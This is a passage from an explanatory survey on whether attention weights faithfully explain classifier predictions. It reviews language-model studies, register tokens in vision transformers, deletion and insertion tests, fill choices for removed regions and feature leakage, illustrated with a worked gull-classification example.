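Researchers who study language software have disputed whether attention weights explain predictions. In their work, the weights apply to words instead of regions. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

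Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The results depended on the encoder, the part of the model that computes the word features. A recurrent encoder processes the text in both directions, so the features at one word can hold information about all the others. With this encoder, τ between weights and gradients averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts. With a simple encoder that processed each word separately, τ was about 0.65 on both.

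Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights in trained models while keeping the word features fixed. Shuffling the weights often had little effect on the output, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, and the difference was often close to the maximum possible. In one scathing film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", yet the model gave the review the same 0.01 probability of being positive. Jain and Wallace concluded that the original heat map could not show why the model gave its answer.

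In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They asked only whether the weights rank the features entering the attention layer by their effect on the output, regardless of how those features relate to the original words. They set some weights to zero, renormalised the rest and ran the final classifier again, as in the gull example. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item did, but in most texts the predicted label stayed the same.

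They also removed items one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Suppose that every region of the gull photograph has evidence of 0.9 for "tern", so that the tern logit is 0.9 whatever the weights. Removing regions in order of attention weight removes the head and then the wing. This raises the gull logit from 1.9 to 4.8 and then to 6, so the label never changes while any region is left. A ranking by gradient would start with the water, and removing only the water lowers the gull logit to 0.875, which changes the label to "tern".

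Serrano and Smith found the same pattern in many of their text classifiers. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder that mixes information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. But in models without such an encoder, the attention weights generally did as well as the gradients or better.

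Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A trained model computes its weights with parameters it learned along with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. A two-class classifier reduces a film review of about 179 words to a single number, so it is no surprise that many sets of weights produce that number.

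"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four diagnostics. The simplest replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones. If the model then performs just as well, the learned weights added little, and in the paper's words "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On one news dataset, the F1 score (an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On a task of recognising diabetes from hospital notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

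Another diagnostic is to retrain the same model from different random starting points and measure how much the attention weights vary without any attempt to manipulate them. In the diabetes task, the weights for one class varied a great deal, so the altered weights that Jain and Wallace had found for that class were less surprising than they had seemed.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also transferred the recurrent model's attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the transferred weights. The recurrent model's weights therefore contained information about which words are useful, and another model could use it.

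For the last diagnostic, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the first model's predictions with different attention weights. This usually worked, although the weights could not differ from the originals as much as Jain and Wallace's had without affecting the predictions. But when they gave the second model's weights to the simple model, its score on film reviews dropped to 0.700. On one of the four datasets, however, the second model's weights were as useful as the originals.

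The reply shows that attention weights are not arbitrary, but not that a region's weight equals its effect on a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their results should make anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation hesitate. In the gull example, a weight of 0.5 on the head might be an excellent general guide, because heads are informative in most photographs, but still have the wrong sign for this photograph.

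### Which arguments apply to images

The arithmetic of Serrano and Smith's test applies unchanged to image classifiers with attention pooling, which also take a weighted average of features. The argument from alternative weights applies too, but its strength depends on the number of classes. To keep a Waterbirds classifier's probabilities the same, alternative weights only have to preserve the difference between its two logits, and a map over 196 patches has 195 weights that can vary freely. For a classifier of all 200 CUB species, they would have to preserve 199 differences at once, which is much harder unless many patches have similar features.

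The correlations that Jain and Wallace measured cannot be applied directly to image classifiers, but the reason for them probably can. The weights agreed poorly with other measures when each word's features could contain information from the whole text. Vision transformers mix information between patches in every layer, so they resemble the recurrent encoder more than the simple one. Serrano and Smith found that labels changed after far fewer removals when a convolutional encoder mixed information only between neighbouring words, but the deep convolutional networks that classify photographs mix information over much larger areas.

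Shuffling weights while keeping features fixed makes sense only for the last weighted sum, because changing the weights of an early layer in a vision transformer changes the features in every later one. The experiment therefore applies to the class token's map in the last layer and has no direct counterpart for attention rollout.

The test with equal weights is easy to run on images by replacing attention pooling with a plain average. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024) uses a method similar to the transfer test, copying the attention maps of a pretrained "teacher" into an untrained "student", which learns everything else itself. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, tried such transfers with 20 teachers from 11 model families. Compared with a network trained without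 a teacher, students did up to 13.9 percentage points better with teachers from seven of the families and up to 5.1 points worse with teachers from the other four.

The failures disappeared when Qin and colleagues gave the student the architectural components that only its teacher had. They also found that how well a teacher's maps located objects did not predict whether the transfer would succeed. Attention patterns in images hold useful information, as Wiegreffe and Pinter found for text, but that information can depend on the rest of the network. Like the original test, these experiments measure whether attention patterns are useful in general, not how much one region of a photograph affects the prediction.

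The type of task may matter as well. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* found that attention weights reflected the model's reasoning when the task was to relate two texts, such as a passage and a question. When there was only one text, the model's answers usually stayed correct even when the weights were shuffled. Labelling a photograph seems closer to the single-text case because it has only one input. However, the violation rates reported by Liu and colleagues suggest that weights can be unreliable even with two inputs, since their transformers combined a photograph with a question.

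### Outlier patches and register tokens

In many vision transformers, the brightest points of the attention map fall on patches of plain sky, water or wall. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) traced these points to patches with unusually long feature vectors. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors had a length below 100, but 2.37% were longer than 150. These long vectors emerged around layer 15 of 40, mostly on patches that looked like their neighbours. They appeared only in the three largest of the six model sizes, and only after about a third of the training.

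Darcet and colleagues then tested what information the outliers hold. A linear classifier recovered a patch's position much less accurately from an outlier than from an ordinary token, but outliers were far more useful for identifying the bird in CUB photographs. A classifier given one ordinary patch token per photograph was right 18.6% of the time, compared with 84.9% for one outlier token and 91.3% for the class token. A token from a blank piece of sky could therefore hold enough information to identify the bird. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network learns which patches are redundant and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

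A bright spot on the background might therefore mean that the network relies on the background to recognize the bird, or that it has stored information about the bird there.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, showed that the location of such a spot can mean little. They found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of a transformer consistently had high activations at the outliers. By changing the activations of such neurons, they could move the outliers and the peaks of attention to any patches they chose, even into the shape of a heart. The stored information still matters, because switching the neurons off lowered the model's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%.

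To fix this, Darcet and colleagues added register tokens to the input. Like the class token, these correspond to no part of the picture, and they give the network somewhere else to store information. A single register removed the visible outliers, and classification accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. Jiang and colleagues achieved a similar effect without retraining by moving the outliers into an extra blank token, and DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 86.3%. Registers are now used in standard designs, including *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer that has four by default.

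Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the original experiments and confirmed that registers clean up DINOv2's attention maps, but their other results complicate the original account. Several small models also had outliers, and in one version of DINOv2, a patch that dominated the attention map did not have an unusually long vector. Checking vector lengths therefore won't find every misleading peak.

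Cleaner maps are also not necessarily more faithful. With registers, the weighted sum that the class token receives has two parts:

output = Σ over patches of a_i v_i + Σ over registers of a_j v_j

Here the *v* are value vectors. The attention map shows only the weights in the first part. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, compared four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. They restricted the class token in the last layer to either the patches or the registers and compared the results with the normal output. In the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the output almost perfectly. In the two larger models they did not, and in the largest the registers came closer than the patches. For one photograph, the largest model produced a clean attention map, but the vector computed from the patches was essentially unrelated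 to the full output, with a cosine similarity of −0.0092. The map had lost its strange bright spots because the information behind them had moved to tokens the map doesn't show.

Registers do not always shift a model's heat maps onto the object. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) scored each patch by how similar its features were to the class token. This score is not an attention weight, but people use both to find the regions that matter. The highest-scoring patch lay within the box around the object in 42.7% of images without registers and 41.5% with them. Masking the higher-scoring half of the patches in the input barely changed the accuracy, while masking low-scoring patches reduced it sharply. Shi and colleagues think information about the object had spread into the background patches.

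### When weight and contribution agree

Attention weights can still rank regions correctly. If two regions both have positive evidence, the one with the larger weight also has the larger contribution as long as

a_i / a_j > e_j / e_i

In the gull example, the head has 1.67 times the wing's weight. If the head's evidence were positive, the head would contribute more than the wing unless the wing's evidence was at least 1.67 times as large. The weights therefore rank the contributions correctly when all the evidence is positive and varies less than the weights do, or when regions with more weight also have more evidence.

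Suppose the head and the water swap evidence values, so that the head has 6, the wing 4 and the water −1. The contributions are now 3.0, 1.2 and −0.2, and the logit is 4.0. Removing the head lowers the logit by 2, removing the wing leaves it unchanged, and removing the water raises it by 1.25. The weights, contributions and effects of removal all rank the regions in the same order, but the map still cannot show that the water counts against "gull".

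Attention weights can rank the regions' contributions to the logit correctly but still not show how much removing each region would change it. If all three regions had evidence of 4, the ranking would be correct, but removing any one region and renormalising the remaining weights would leave the logit at 4, because the other regions supply the same evidence.

The language experiments suggest where these conditions are likely to hold. Attention explained predictions best in models whose word features described only the word itself. Among Jain and Wallace's recurrent models, one that recognised diabetes from hospital notes was an exception. A few words were strong signs of the disease, and changing the weights changed the prediction. A bird classifier might behave similarly if it processed regions separately and one distinctive mark, such as a puffin's beak, determined the species. Eisenberg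 and colleagues remove one cause of disagreement by giving each class its own weights, so a region no longer receives weight for "gull" merely because it helps the model recognise terns. But the formula still doesn't ensure that the weights for "gull" match the evidence for that class.

With attention pooling and a linear head, nobody has to rely on this agreement, because the classifier already computes each region's contribution and software can display it. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions more broadly why anyone who wants to know which inputs matter should prefer attention weights to methods designed to measure that. Those methods have weaknesses too, and Jain and Wallace warn against treating gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth about a model. But a contribution at least has a sign, and in the original gull example the contributions would have shown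 that the gull's head counted against the answer and that the water supported it as much as the wing did.

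## Testing explanations by removing and restoring regions

In a classifier with attention pooling and a linear head, software can calculate each region's contribution exactly. Most classifiers are more complicated, so researchers usually test a heat map by changing the picture. If the map ranks the regions correctly, removing the highest-ranked ones should quickly lower the classifier's confidence in its answer, and restoring only those should quickly raise it again.

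### Deletion and insertion

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) turned this idea into two scores that many later studies use. They wanted a test that did not rely on human-drawn outlines of the object, since a classifier may recognise cars partly by the road beneath them.

The deletion test has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the whole photograph and record the probability of the predicted class.
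2. Remove the region, or a fixed number of pixels, that the map ranks highest, and record the new probability.
3. Repeat with the next-highest until nothing is left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction removed and calculate the area under the curve.

With *n* equal steps and recorded probabilities p_0 to p_n, the area is:

area = (1/n) Σ_{k=1}^{n} (p_{k−1} + p_k) / 2

A low area is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from an empty or heavily blurred picture and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a high area is good.

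The gull photograph from the previous section can serve as an example. Its head, wing and water have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their evidence for "gull" is −1, 4 and 6. Suppose that "tern" is the only other class and that its logit is always 0.9. After each removal the classifier renormalises the remaining weights, and with no regions left it gives each class a probability of 0.5. The probability of "gull" then changes as follows:

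| Regions removed | By attention weight (head, wing, water) | By evidence (water, wing, head) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| One | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Two | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| All three | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Area under the curve | 0.86 | 0.41 |

The attention ranking does badly because removing the head raises the classifier's confidence in the gull class. For insertion, the two areas swap, because inserting regions in one order produces the same partial pictures as deleting them in the opposite order, and these two rankings happen to be opposites.

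### Comparing a score with chance

An area of 0.41 is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the gull example, the average deletion score over all six possible orders is 0.66, so ranking regions by evidence does better than chance and ranking them by attention does worse.

Tests on real pictures need the same comparison, because the score depends on the classifier as well as the map. A classifier that gives its answer a probability of 0.4 will tend to have a lower deletion score than one that starts at 0.9, whatever the map. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of networks with many of their connections removed, adjusts for this in two ways. It divides each score by the probability that the network gave its answer for the whole picture, and it measures how far the map beats a random map on the same picture. The two adjustments can give opposite results. When the researchers retrained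 the reduced networks by distillation (learning to imitate another network), insertion scores improved relative to random maps but fell relative to the original probability.

Some well-known methods do not beat a random order. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion scores for four networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. On three of them, maps made by occlusion scored below the random baseline, for example 0.154 against 0.233. Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and records the change in the output, so it measures an effect directly. Its poor result may therefore be due as much to the insertion test as to the maps.

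A random order is a weak baseline when segments differ in size, because removing a large segment takes away more of the image, and a map could do well just by ranking large segments first. A same-area control instead removes randomly chosen segments of about the same size as those the map selected. If the map beats this control, its advantage does not come from size alone.

### The test of SEG-MIL-CBM on CUB

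Eisenberg and colleagues used both controls when they tested SEG-MIL-CBM, their classifier with class-specific attention over segments, on 3,000 CUB test photographs. Three pretrained models prepare the segments. CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase, picks the phrases that best fit the photograph from a fixed list. Grounding DINO draws boxes around what these phrases describe, and SAM traces an outline inside each box. The software discards segments that are very small or very large and merges those that overlap heavily.

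SEG-MIL-CBM cuts out each segment and encodes it separately, so a segment's features cannot contain information from outside its outline. One linear layer turns the features h_i into scores for the phrases, and a second turns those scores into evidence for each species:

e_ic = w_c · (W h_i + b) + b_c

Some versions also rescale the evidence according to the segment's area. During training, an extra penalty keeps the phrase scores close to CLIP's. The classifier's accuracy on CUB is 77.4%, compared with 81.0% for a plain linear classifier on CLIP features.

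To delete a segment, Eisenberg and colleagues replaced its feature vector with zeros and ran the rest of the model again, including the attention calculation. For insertion, they started with zeros everywhere and restored the vectors. They also recorded how often the answer stayed the same with only the top segment, and how often it changed without the top five:

| Ranking of segments | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Answer kept with top segment only | Answer changed without top five |
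|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight times evidence | 0.444 | 0.670 | 90.5% | 22.2% |
| Attention weight alone | 0.445 | 0.670 | 90.5% | 22.2% |
| Segment area | 0.475 | 0.657 | 84.8% | 18.3% |
| CLIP score | 0.486 | 0.656 | 84.9% | 17.6% |
| Evidence alone | 0.474 | 0.650 | 83.5% | 19.8% |
| Same-area random | 0.497 | 0.647 | 83.3% | 15.7% |
| Random | 0.555 | 0.620 | 68.2% | 6.9% |

The model's own ranking beats every control, but about half of its advantage over a random order comes from segment size. On deletion, it beats the random order by 0.111 and the same-area control by 0.053. On insertion, the margins are 0.050 and 0.023. Ranking segments by area, without using the classifier, is better than either random control.

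The classifier gave the same answer for 77.8% of the photographs even after the top five segments were removed. Segments can overlap, so removing the one for the beak may leave another that shows the whole bird, including the beak. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the beak was unimportant.

The attention weights alone ranked segments practically as well as the full contributions did. This is good reason to think that the weights in this model identify the segments that matter, and it fits the language experiments, where attention ranked words best in models that processed each word separately. Having separate weights for each species may also help. Evidence alone gave a worse ranking, so the weights probably determine most of the order of the contributions.

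Deletion and insertion use only the order of the regions, so contributions of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.1 would get the same scores as contributions of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The tie does not show that a segment with twice the weight has twice the effect, or that every highlighted segment supports the answer. It also does not show that attention maps in ordinary vision transformers are equally good, since those networks mix information between patches before the final weighted sum.

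Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that the test mainly measures whether the model selects the right regions. To find out whether the evidence term adds anything, they compared the phrases attached to the segments with CUB's attribute labels. Mean average precision, which is higher when the correct attributes are ranked first, was 18.4% for phrases ranked by contribution, 17.1% for phrases ranked using attention, and 11.2% for random attributes. This supports using contributions to name features of the bird, but it measures agreement with human labels, which by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument is not evidence of faithfulness.

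Replacing a segment's features with zeros also differs from leaving the segment out. Under the model's formulas, a vector of zeros still receives an attention weight and a fixed amount of evidence, so it still affects the logit. The model has probably never processed such a vector in training.

### What to put in place of a removed region

Removing part of a photograph leaves a gap that the experimenter has to fill. If the experimenter covers the gull with a flat grey patch, the classifier may lose confidence simply because it wasn't trained on such pictures, which would make the gull seem more important than it was. The gull would seem less important than it was if the classifier could still recognise it from the outline of the patch, which may also happen.

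Black is a common fill for removed regions, but black shapes are rare in photographs and have sharp edges. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, fill removed patches with the median colour of the training pictures, which is less extreme than black but still leaves a flat patch. Blurring a region avoids sharp edges but keeps its coarse colours, so a blurred sea may still look like water.

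Petsiuk and colleagues filled in missing pixels differently in their two tests. For insertion, they started with a blurred copy of the image and restored its pixels, because the classifier might mistake an oval piece of the picture on a plain canvas for a balloon. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value, because good classifiers can often work out what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

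Removed regions can also be filled with random noise. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) generate noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the photograph. They also train their classifier on pictures partly filled with this noise, so that the test pictures are more familiar to it. A second network chooses which parts of each picture to keep. On 500 ImageNet photographs, its masks scored 0.160 for deletion and 0.575 for insertion, while occlusion maps scored 0.187 and 0.572. But over roughly the first 20% of pixels removed or restored, the occlusion maps changed the prediction faster in both tests. The scores don't show this because they measure the area under the whole curve.

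In a vision transformer, a researcher can avoid filling the gap by dropping the patch's token, so that no other token can attend to it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared this with three fills on breast scans, using a classifier with three possible diagnoses. These are the deletion scores for some of the maps:

| Map | Black | White | Lowest intensity in the scan | Dropped patches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
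| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM seems no better than a random map when removed patches are filled with black, but it is better by 0.095 when they are dropped. The black value lay outside the range of intensities in the test scans, and even the random map scored close to one third, the probability of each diagnosis under random guessing. Filling almost any patches with black seems to have disrupted the classifier's predictions so much that the order of removal hardly mattered.

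The best-scoring map also differs between fills: it is rollout with gradients under the black fill and Grad-CAM under the white one, but the confidence intervals of these two maps overlap. The study is therefore better evidence that a bad fill can hide real differences between methods than that it can reverse the order of the best ones. The researchers prefer dropping patches because this removes the information completely and leaves the other intensities unchanged. However, a transformer may never have seen incomplete images in training, and a larger gap between the methods does not prove that their order is right.

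*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion over insertion because deletion's first steps stay close to the original photograph, whereas insertion starts with an image unlike any real photograph. It also found that sharper maps tend to do better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion. *Look at the Variance!* adds that the first few steps largely determine both scores. When the researchers in the breast-scan study dropped patches, Grad-CAM and rollout with gradients had the same deletion score over the whole curve, but rollout with gradients did slightly better over the first 30% (0.110 against 0.117, where lower is better).

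Retraining is another way to deal with unfamiliar pictures. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* summarises work by Hooker and colleagues, who removed the highest-ranked pixels from the pictures and trained a new network on what was left. If the pixels were important, the new network should be less accurate. Several explanation methods did little better than a random ranking.

The retrained network has learned to deal with the fill, but it may not use the same evidence as the original. Suppose the original classifier uses the sea to recognise gulls, and a faithful map ranks the sea highest. With the sea removed, a new network may learn to use the beak and be just as accurate, and the test would count against the map even though it is faithful. Retraining therefore measures whether the removed pixels held information that no other part of the picture could supply, so it is a poor way to check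 whether a particular classifier has a background shortcut.

### Randomised networks, measured effects and synthetic birds

Model randomisation tests whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Researchers replace some or all of the learned parameters with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot explain what the network learned, even if it outlines the bird neatly. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Adebayo and colleagues used such tests to show that some heat maps can be insensitive to a model's parameters or its training labels.

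For an attention map, the result of a parameter randomisation test depends on which parameters a researcher randomises. The classification head comes after the last attention layer, so randomising only the head ruins the predictions but leaves the map unchanged. Randomising the earlier layers would normally change the map, but this shows only that the map depends on those layers, so a map that passes the test can still rank the regions wrongly.

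A more direct test is to remove each region separately and compare the measured effects with the values on the map. In the original gull example, the attention weights rank the regions in the opposite order to the measured effects, so Kendall's τ is −1. The test can detect a wrong order that a reader glancing at the map would miss. But if two patches of sea supply the same evidence, removing them one at a time may wrongly suggest that neither matters.

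A variant called faithfulness correlation removes random groups of pixels and correlates the change in the output with the total importance the map gives each group. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 13 explanation methods and eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average correlations all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for individual photographs typically varied by more than 0.2. The methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57).

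The methods may still differ in how faithful they are. Each removal affected only 224 values, less than half a percent of a 224-by-224-pixel image, so the changes in the output may have been too small to measure reliably. Nishankar and colleagues also used the absolute values of the maps, so a method could gain nothing from correctly showing that a region counted against the answer. They limit their conclusion to these standard settings and note that other settings might give different results.

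*FunnyBirds* (2023) avoids artificial gaps by using computer-generated birds. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented species. Each complete bird has five parts, and each species has its own combination of part types. A researcher can generate the same bird without its beak, so no grey patch marks where the beak was. Removing a part never turns the bird into another valid species. Researchers also know exactly which pixels belong to each part. A human expert identified the species with 97.4% accuracy, so the task is solvable.

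A researcher can use these pictures to measure how much a classifier relies on the beak and check whether its heat map gives the beak the right importance. This can reveal mistakes that a researcher using CUB photographs might confuse with the effects of an unnatural fill. But the test requires a classifier trained on the invented species, and a method that explains that classifier well may not work for one trained on photographs. The scenes also contain background objects, but the networks learned to ignore them, so FunnyBirds in its standard form is not a good test of whether a heat map can reveal a background shortcut.

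### Attention compared with other methods

In recent tests, attention usually ranks regions better than chance but worse than methods that use gradients for a particular class. The results for birds are more mixed. Two studies from 2026 compared attention rollout with gradient-based maps on CUB. Their deletion scores, where lower is better, come from different procedures, so only scores in the same row are comparable:

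| Classifier | Attention rollout | Gradient-based maps |
|---|---:|---:|
| DINOv2 with a linear head | 0.28 | Grad-CAM 0.17, Layer-CAM 0.28 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.120 | Rollout with gradients 0.176 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.181 | Rollout with gradients 0.143 |

The first row comes from Wen, Shao and Lei (2026), in *CARE*. Layer-CAM is a version of Grad-CAM that uses the gradient at each location separately. On insertion, Layer-CAM scored 0.77, rollout 0.73 and Grad-CAM 0.61, so rollout did better than Grad-CAM there but worse on deletion.

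Wen and colleagues proposed a classifier with a separate learned token for each species, whose attention over the patches serves as that species' map. These maps scored 0.16 for deletion and 0.86 for insertion, better than all three methods above. But they explain a different classifier, which classified 78.5% of the photographs correctly, compared with 89.6% for the one with a linear head. The two classifiers may also differ in confidence and in how missing pixels affect them. Determining whether the maps themselves are better would require scoring a random ranking on each classifier.

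The other two rows come from Kibria and Lafond, who found that the better method depended on the size of the network. Although rollout ignores the class, it did better than the version with gradients in the smaller ViT-B/16, but it did worse in the larger ViT-L/16. The same reversal occurred when they removed the lowest-ranked patches first, and in networks they had first trained to caption the bird pictures.

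On the breast scans, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports the most informative comparison of attention with chance. With dropped patches, last-layer attention scored 0.407 for deletion and 0.562 for insertion, and rollout scored 0.413 and 0.565. Random maps scored 0.512 and 0.505, so both kinds of attention clearly beat chance on deletion. Grad-CAM did better still, at 0.336 and 0.637. But when the researchers averaged each gradient-based map over the diagnoses, most of the advantage disappeared, and Grad-CAM scored only 0.475 and 0.528. Attention may therefore do worse in this comparison largely because it produces the same map for every class.

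Results for rollout are less favourable on larger collections of everyday photographs. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed the 196 patches of each picture one by one, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and subtracted the area under the first curve from the area under the second. A larger difference is better. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.269, while three class-specific methods scored between 0.340 and 0.382. On a two-class version of VOC, another photograph collection, rollout scored 0.148 and the others between 0.403 and 0.463. The paper filled the removed patches with zeros, which may partly affect the results.

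Nishankar and colleagues also calculated a second correlation, the faithfulness estimate, for which they removed pixels in larger groups. On ViT-B/16, rollout had the lowest average of all 13 methods, at −0.120, while the best method reached only 0.089. Rollout maps were the most stable when the researchers slightly changed the pictures, but they were also among the most spread out. A nearly uniform map can be stable because it barely distinguishes one region from another. Methods that located objects well on one network often did not on another, and the average rank correlation between networks was 0.35.

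In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a small vision transformer with attention rollout had less than half the deletion score of either kind of convolutional network, and the highest insertion score. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better, but these results do not show that rollout is the better explanation, because each network had its own explanation method. The transformer might have lost confidence faster than the others with any map.

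Tests of alignment can favour a different method from tests of faithfulness. In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) asked medical experts to draw boxes around the disease in 50 pictures from each of four datasets, and checked whether the brightest point of each map fell inside the box. For breast tumours, the brightest point of the last-layer attention map was inside the box in 18% to 52% of the pictures, depending on how the network was pretrained, compared with at most 12% for Grad-CAM. Yet Grad-CAM was among the most faithful methods in the 2026 breast-scan study. The two studies used different scans and networks, which may explain part of the contrast. But Chung and colleagues could not have told from a bright point on the tumour whether the classifier relied on the tumour.

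## How the features at one region carry information from the rest of the image

A large weight on a gull's beak is evidence that the classifier used the beak, but only if the features stored there describe the beak. Aniraj and colleagues use the term "locality assumption" for the idea that the features stored at a part of an object mainly encode information about that part. Every map over regions depends on this assumption, whether the map shows attention weights, Grad-CAM values or contributions. The assumption fails when the features at a region carry information from elsewhere in the image, which is called leakage.

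Even with leakage, a region's contribution to a logit in attention pooling is its weight times its evidence. But the evidence comes from the region's feature vector, and only indirectly from its pixels. Suppose the beak contributes 3 to the "gull" logit, and its vector also holds information about the grey wings. Painting the wings brown might lower the beak's contribution to 1, even though the beak's appearance and attention weight haven't changed. The attention map shows the beak's weight correctly, but part of the evidence that weight multiplies comes from the wings.

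Some of the tests in the previous sections cannot detect whether a region's features carry information from elsewhere in the image. When Serrano and Smith set a weight to zero, they removed the corresponding vector together with any information that had leaked into it. This is late masking, because the network had already processed the whole input. Early masking removes regions before the network processes the image, so no information from them can reach the remaining features. SEG-MIL-CBM also prevents this leakage, because it encodes each segment separately.

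Lappe and Giese discuss a related assumption, which they call the patch integration assumption. Under this assumption, a transformer's output for the whole image is a weighted average of the patch features. Their register experiments, described above, showed that the assumption can fail in large models. Even when it is true, a map of the weights can mislead if the patch features are not local.

### Receptive fields

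In a convolutional network, each feature vector can carry information from its whole receptive field, the area of the image that can affect it. With filters three pixels wide, each layer adds one pixel on every side, so ten layers give a field 21 pixels wide. Most classifiers also halve the grid several times, and each halving doubles how many pixels each later layer adds. Near the end of a deep network, the field can cover most of the image, while the heat map still shows the vector as a small square.

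*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) measures the effect in prototype classifiers. A prototype classifier learns feature vectors that stand for typical parts, such as a certain kind of wing, and scores a class by how closely regions of the photograph match that class's prototypes. Its explanation consists of the best-matching regions, often shown next to the training pictures they resemble.

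For every CUB test photograph, Sacha and colleagues found the prototype with the strongest match and drew the box that the classifier would show to a user. This box encloses the highest tenth of the values on the prototype's similarity map. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, making small changes chosen to weaken the match as much as possible. If the matched features depended only on pixels inside the box, the match could not change. In ProtoPNet, the classifier that introduced this design, the match fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%.

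With VGG16, a backbone with a narrower receptive field, the match fell by only 7.0%. But a wide field doesn't force a network to use distant pixels. When the researchers kept the original backbone but covered random rectangles of the training pictures, the match fell by 5.0%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs rose slightly, to 78.6%. These drops come from the most damaging changes to outside pixels that the researchers could find, so ordinary changes to the scene would probably affect the match less.

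### Self-attention, layer by layer

In a vision transformer, leakage can start in the first layer, because self-attention already connects all the tokens there. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, use a simplified model to show how this can build up. It keeps only the attention and the residual connection:

h_i′ = h_i + a_iC h_C + Σ_j a_ij h_j

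Here h_i is the vector of patch *i* before the layer, and h_i′ is its vector after the layer. h_C is the class token's vector, a_iC is the weight that patch *i* gives the class token, and the sum runs over all the patches. Each layer adds some of the class token's vector, which by then may describe the whole bird, to the patch's old vector.

Ma and colleagues then assume that the class token's vector keeps its direction from layer to layer, and that every patch gives it a weight of at least ε. Let ρ be the largest distance between any patch vector and the class token's vector, divided by the length of the latter. They prove that each layer shrinks it:

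ρ′ ≤ (1 − ε/2) ρ

If ε is 0.2, each layer removes at least 10% of the difference, so at most 28% is left after 12 layers. A beak patch and a tail patch would then both resemble the class token, and therefore each other. The model leaves out the value matrices and feed-forward networks of real transformers, so the formula explains how patches could lose their local content but cannot predict how fast they do.

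Some trained networks stay local for much longer than this. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, looked at which patches activated individual features of a ViT-B/16. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, a feature in layer 5 responded to nearly all the gravel patches and to none of the lizard. They found similar maps in all deeper layers except the last, where activity spread almost evenly over the picture.

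Researchers tested the last layer by applying the classification head, without retraining it, to single patch tokens instead of the class token. On ImageNet, the head was right 75.75% of the time on average with a single patch token, compared with 84.20% with the class token. A last-layer token from the corner of a photograph is therefore usually enough to identify the object in the middle. This means that a map drawn over that layer's tokens assigns different locations to nearly interchangeable vectors.

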